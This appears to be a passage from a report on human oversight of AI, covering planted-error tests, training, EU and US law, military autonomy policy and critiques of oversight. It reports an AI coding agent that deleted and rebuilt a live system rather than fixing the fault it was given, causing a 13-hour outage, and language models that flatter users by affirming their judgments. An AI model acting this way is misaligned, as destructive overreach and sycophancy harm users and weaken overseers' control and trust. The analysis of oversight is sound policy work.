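A useful estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. If radiologists catch 12 of 20, their true catch rate could be from about 40% to 80%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. At £20 per review, the 100 films would cost £2,000 in staff time. The hospital also needs films the machine is known to have read correctly, because a radiologist who rejected every reading would catch every planted error.

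The hospital must make sure that no planted reading reaches a patient's record. It must also tell staff that it runs such tests, or staff may see the tests as traps. Even a well-run programme covers only faults that somebody thought of. The hospital whose X-ray system had learned to look for drains might have planted hundreds of errors without including a collapsed lung that had no drain.

### Scheduled work without AI

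Working regularly without AI could preserve skills that automation would otherwise erode, but it can harm patients if doctors practise on real cases. If AI raises the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find a growth by 8.1 percentage points, doing one in ten without it would mean missing growths in about 81 patients per 10,000. Weakened skills would harm far fewer patients, about six per 10,000, if the software were off 1% of the time. Better-practised doctors might also catch more of the AI's errors when they do use it, but nobody has measured whether this would make up the difference.

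Doctors can mostly avoid this drawback by practising on recordings of past patients. With X-rays, they can also read each film before the software shows its answer, so they get practice and the patient still benefits from the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing may be worthwhile for this reason, even though it did not improve accuracy in their study. They did not measure skills over time, so this remains a hypothesis.

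People practicing without AI need feedback from a source other than the AI. Vicente and Matute describe their earlier experiment, in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after it was gone. A doctor who has picked up such a habit could repeat it in every practice session. Comparing the doctor's answers with biopsies or later diagnoses would reveal the habit, which feedback based on the AI's answers would reinforce.

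### Simulator practice

Simulators let people experience failures that are rare or dangerous in real work. If a machine errs once in 200 films, a radiologist who reads 50 films a day encounters an error about every four days. A practice set with 20 errors provides as many errors as about 80 days of ordinary work, with immediate feedback. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends simulations in which the AI is set up to give wrong advice. It also recommends time-outs whenever the AI's advice conflicts with what doctors find at the bedside.

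Aviation's long experience with simulators is a reason to choose carefully what people rehearse. In a study by Casner and colleagues, Boeing 747 pilots who had practised with puzzling instruments handled false speed readings no better than those who had not. Airlines may rehearse too few kinds of fault, so hospitals should vary the errors in each session and include some sessions without any. Otherwise doctors may learn to recognise the exercise rather than diagnose a fault.

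The 747 experiment does not show that simulator practice is useless, because the researchers did not randomly assign pilots to different training. A better test would give some overseers varied practice and others none, then compare how many new kinds of error each group caught several months later.

### Moral exercises

*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) proposes structured group activities to develop people's ability to notice ethical problems, such as a triage rule that treats someone unfairly. This is a different skill from spotting a wrong diagnosis. The activities draw on virtue ethics, which holds that people acquire good judgement through practice, and on the way early monastic communities made decisions together.

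Participants read about an AI system and privately write down a risk and a recommendation. They then sit in a circle and take turns reading their notes aloud, without comment, while the others write down what they hear. Next, each person picks an important recommendation made by someone else. In the full version, small groups discuss and rank the recommendations, considering unusual concerns as well as popular ones.

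Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilot studies in 2024:

- **A company in Milan.** Thirteen employees spent four hours on an AI assistant that the company was testing. They worried about outdated documents, and about colleagues talking to one another less.
- **A research workshop in Germany.** Twenty participants had 90 minutes to discuss an AI tutor at a fictional university. Many used stock phrases such as "human in the loop", which the researchers took as a sign that they were less personally engaged.
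- **A German university course.** Fifteen students spent 90 minutes on a chatbot for academic and emotional support. One said they would have put sustainability first if working alone, but the group concentrated on shared concerns such as privacy.

The employees rated the exercise 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.2 for stimulating ethical reflection. The company used a report of the results when it developed the assistant further. The exercise therefore seems practical and can produce advice that an organisation is willing to use.

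The pilots could not show that anyone became a better overseer. They had no comparison group and did not test participants' judgement before and after. Only the company's employees filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers moderated the sessions. Participants discussed how to design or introduce a system but did not have to decide whether to override one. Crafa and Scantamburlo acknowledge that the effect on people is hard to measure. In their theory, moral judgement develops through regular practice, so one session could not have tested it properly.

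Differences in rank also caused problems in the sessions. Some employees felt that reading aloud in turn gave everyone an equal voice, while others worried about mixing people of different ranks. An overseer who won't criticise a system in front of a manager during an exercise is unlikely to stop that system during a busy shift.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

An organisation that doesn't know why its overseers miss the machine's mistakes can waste money on a remedy for the wrong problem. Recording the overseers' first answers and planting some errors would help it find out.

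| Failure | What the records would show | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | The overseer approves errors without opening the evidence, but finds them when asked to look | Fewer cases per person, and planted errors with feedback |
| Anchoring | The overseer finds the error when working alone, but not after seeing the machine's answer | An answer recorded first, and a clear statement of how often the machine is wrong |
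| Lack of knowledge | The overseer misses the error even when working alone and looking carefully | Teaching, then varied practice with independent feedback |
| Lack of authority | The overseer reports the error, but the machine's decision stands | Power to stop the system, and enough time to use it |

When overseers are inattentive, the first step should be to reduce their workload. Planting errors to test a radiologist's attention cannot make the radiologist careful if the hospital allows only four seconds per film. Adding explanations could make matters worse, because the radiologist would have more to read in the same four seconds.

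If overseers record their own answer before seeing the machine's, the machine can't influence their initial judgement, but they may still abandon that judgement afterwards, as some physicians did in the heart-sound experiment. When a doctor and the machine seriously disagree, a hospital could send the case to a second doctor who sees neither answer, instead of only inviting the first doctor to reconsider. This would add a reading for each serious disagreement, and none of these experiments tested it.

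Cognitive forcing cannot supply missing knowledge. Someone who has never learned to recognise a heart murmur will still record a wrong answer if asked to give one before seeing the machine's. Moral exercises might help an overseer who understands the medicine but has not considered whom a rule disadvantages.

These experiments provide the least evidence about lack of authority, because every physician in the heart-sound and nudge trials was free to reject the AI's advice. In a working hospital, a nurse may see that the triage software has ranked a patient too low and still need a manager's permission to change the order. Better warnings would only show the nurse more errors they cannot correct. The hospital has to let the nurse move the patient up the queue first and explain afterwards, and accept that some overrides will be wrong.

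## What law and military policy require of overseers

Legislators can require a hospital to let nurses override triage software without a manager's permission. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to give this power to the people who oversee systems it classes as high-risk, including those that sort emergency patients, screen job applicants or assess people's credit. However, these duties do not apply yet.

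### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in Article 14 (current text in European Commission, *Article 14*) fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and must enable the overseer to do five things.

| What the overseer must be able to do | With the X-ray system |
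|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Know that it does worse on films from an old scanner, and notice if its results change |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a confident "normal" may be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 90% means for this patient |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Write a different report, or correct one the system has filed |
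| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Switch off automatic filing and send the unread films to a radiologist |

These duties make oversight possible but don't guarantee it works. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch, and it requires measures only "as appropriate and proportionate". It also doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. A hospital could let the system file normal films on its own, with a radiologist on the loop, if the safeguards suited the risk.

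The duty about automation bias is probably the weakest of the five, because people who know about the tendency can still follow wrong advice, as the physicians with 20 hours of AI training did. The duty to explain the system's limits is more useful, but a provider can explain only the limits it knows about. In the hypothetical example of a system that recognised collapsed lungs by their drains, the developer did not know that the system relied on the drains.

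Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A hospital that named the nurse as overseer but made the nurse wait for a manager's consent would probably breach the authority requirement. It is less clear whether allowing four seconds per film would breach the support requirement, since the Act does not specify how many cases an overseer may have to check.

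The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Keeping the checks separate can greatly reduce errors. If each checker wrongly accepts one false match in five and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in 25. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at one in five. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider two checks disproportionate, although a false match can do serious harm there.

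These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the areas affected. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The hypothetical X-ray system would normally fall into this group. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

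### When a score decides the case

An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human intervene.

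The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since a bank could have a clerk confirm every refusal and say that a person had decided. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

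The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the customer would have to ask the bank how the score worked and the bank didn't know.

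The judgment does not ban credit scores, because the exceptions still apply. It also sets no numerical threshold for when a lender draws "strongly" on one. Suppose loan officers at one bank refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, while those at another refuse 60. The first bank looks much more like SCHUFA's customers, but its officers might have refused the same people after reading their files without the score. A better test would give officers identical files with different scores. If their decisions change with the score, the score is determining the outcome, even when an officer formally makes the decision.

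### Decisions reserved for a clinician

Some laws also specify which professionals must make the decision. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, may do so, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

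The ban on software does not mention approving care. This makes sense under the review rule, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, whereas a wrong denial may leave a sick person untreated.

The California law doesn't specify how carefully the clinician must review each case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process concerned payment after treatment, so it denied nobody care. A doctor can hardly consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so denying care that way would probably break the California law. But the law sets no minimum time, and it allows the clinician to see the software's recommendation before forming a view. A doctor who spends two minutes on each case and agrees with the software every time could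 be complying fully or only approving its decisions. To tell which, a regulator would need to know what the doctor had read.

### Human judgment over weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but it doesn't require manual control or a human in the loop. Once a person has assessed the situation and chosen to deploy the weapon, it can operate by itself.

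Suppose a commander knows that enemy tanks are crossing an empty valley and sends a drone to attack any tank it finds there within the next hour. The commander has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target, and nobody approves the individual strikes. The directive requires testing to show that a weapon will keep to such limits. A weapon that cannot complete the attack within them must stop or request further input from the operator. The commander has made a moral decision in advance. Like other such decisions, it has the weakness that the commander knows less about the valley after 50 minutes than at the start.

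The US government was deliberately vague about what level of human judgment is "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the United States said that the right level depends on the circumstances. A ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to respond, while officers planning a raid may have days. This flexibility is reasonable, but it makes it hard for an outsider to show that a commander used too little judgment.

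The directive relies on senior officials to limit autonomous weapons before anyone uses them. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Exemptions from this review include supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so the public cannot judge how strict it is.

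Even officials can describe the policy inaccurately. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't require this. If the official was describing current practice, commanders could change that practice without changing the directive.

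#### Targets that an operator selected

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific group of targets. Just Security describes drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters in the 20 minutes before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, the software makes part of the selection that the operator was supposed to make.

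Software can also select targets without being part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that people still read the directive as applying to the drone or missile, although the important choice may happen in the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets. It proposes extending the definition to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

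A person who approves targets from such software is formally in the loop but may have little time to check them. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers presumably shared the work, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a target. Still, the pace suggests that a definition limited to the weapon itself may miss much of the delegation.

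### The 2026 disputes over autonomous weapons

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the department's website still carries the January 2023 version.

Congress may write some of the policy into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require operators to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) adds that the weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and that the department would have to track failures and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a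 nuclear weapon. Like Article 14, it lists what the overseer must be able to do, but NOTUS notes that it does not specify what human judgment would involve.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed whether a supplier may set stricter limits than the government does. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous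 Weapon Systems* (2026), and a legal battle followed.

The June memorandum states that no company should be able to disable, degrade or significantly change an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that observers largely regard these provisions as a response to the dispute, and that the memorandum leaves accountability to the chain of command rather than to outside regulators.

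The government has a good argument against a supplier that could switch off a system during an operation, since soldiers might die and the supplier's managers do not answer to voters. The argument is weaker against a company that states its limits before it sells anything, because the armed forces can buy from someone else. "Any lawful use" is also a broad permission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although Just Security knows of no report that American forces have deployed an offensive one. But if every supplier set its own conditions, private contracts would determine much of the country's policy on the use of force.

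International talks have not settled the matter either. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines. In 2016 they agreed to set up a group of government experts. The UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. In July 2026, Just Security reported that the talks had missed their main goals, partly because countries disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. The group's mandate required it to report to a review conference in November.

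### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

Ben Green, a different researcher from the Green who defined moral deskilling, thinks that many such rules do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. His argument has two parts:

1. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot.
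2. By promising oversight that does not work, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, and they let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

The experiments on failed review support the first part, although their results depend on the task and the design. The second part is harder to prove, because it requires knowing whether an agency would have rejected the algorithm without the promise of oversight. Medsker and Virmani (2026) make a similar argument about companies in *The accountability vacuum*. They say a required review step often works as a liability shield, since the company can blame the person who should have stopped the error.

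One example is an outage at Amazon in December 2025. The company's programming agent, Kiro, had to fix a fault in a service that tracks customers' costs, but it deleted and rebuilt the live system instead, taking the service down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That was partly true, but Amazon did not explain why it had let the agent act where an engineer would have needed approval. It required two people to approve engineers' changes and had not extended that rule to the agent.

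Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before using it. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For example, a public hospital that wanted its radiologists to oversee the X-ray system would first have to measure how many planted errors they caught. Article 14 does not require such evidence about overseers.

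The main risk of Green's proposal is delay. If the new system makes a quarter as many errors as the current arrangement, patients suffer avoidable errors while officials collect evidence. A fair test would therefore compare the system and its overseers with what the hospital does now, which may also be poorly supervised. Agencies could collect the evidence in a small trial, as long as people could still get a decision from someone else.

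#### Someone to appeal to

Defenders of human oversight can reply that even a fallible overseer gives affected people someone to appeal to. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that, besides correcting errors, people in such systems may justify a decision, take responsibility for it, or treat the person affected with dignity. A benefits officer who misses most of the errors when reviewing files might still recognise one when a claimant brings in a payslip missing from the system's records.

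This is a good reason to keep a person available, but appeals do not make up for a review step that fails. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people and its reviewers catch 200 of the errors. If a tenth of the other 800 people appeal and three-quarters of those appeals succeed, 60 more errors are corrected. The remaining 740 people are still wrongly refused, and they may be the ones least able to complain. Appeals also work only if people know they can challenge the decision and an official has the power to reverse it.

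Not every appeal depends on an overseer. Medsker and Virmani describe how Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline refused to honour it and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. Nobody had been checking the chatbot's answers, but Moffatt could still hold the company to account. The case was unusually simple, with one victim, one wrong statement and a tribunal able to hear it.

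Green's criticism and the reply are compatible. The law could require an agency to prove that its reviewers catch errors before counting them as a safeguard, and also to provide a person who hears appeals. But the right to appeal is not evidence that the system is safe.

### Oversight as a relationship between people

Most of these rules focus on one overseer and one machine. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people. It draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in radiology, policing, law and other fields comes from interacting with others as well as from individual knowledge. If so, training one doctor and installing a stop button is not enough to give a hospital a good overseer.

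Banks writes that doctors who disagree about a case learn from each other, but an AI system's confident answer may make them less likely to ask a colleague. She also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did this. She expects professionals who get used to such agreement to become less tolerant of criticism, which would make them worse overseers.

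Relationships between professionals and developers also matter. The hypothetical hospital's failure with the drains fits Banks's account well, since the developer and the radiologists each knew only half of what they needed to foresee it. A conversation between them might have revealed the danger, but a radiologist looking at one film at a time would have had little chance of noticing it. Banks also includes the relationship between professionals and the people their decisions affect, such as the benefits officer and the claimant with the payslip.

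Her account is a theory, and she reports no experiment showing that better relationships lead overseers to catch more errors. Hospitals could test part of it by having staff in some departments meet weekly, with the developer present, to discuss cases where they disagreed with the AI. They could then compare how many planted errors each department caught. Colleagues can also reinforce one another's mistakes, particularly if a senior doctor trusts the machine and nobody wants to object.

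A law based only on relationships would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can more easily check whether a stop button works than whether colleagues talk frankly. It could also spread responsibility so widely that nobody had to act. But legislators could require some of the conditions Banks describes, such as time to consult a colleague and a way to report faults to the developer, and still require that a named person have the authority to stop the system.
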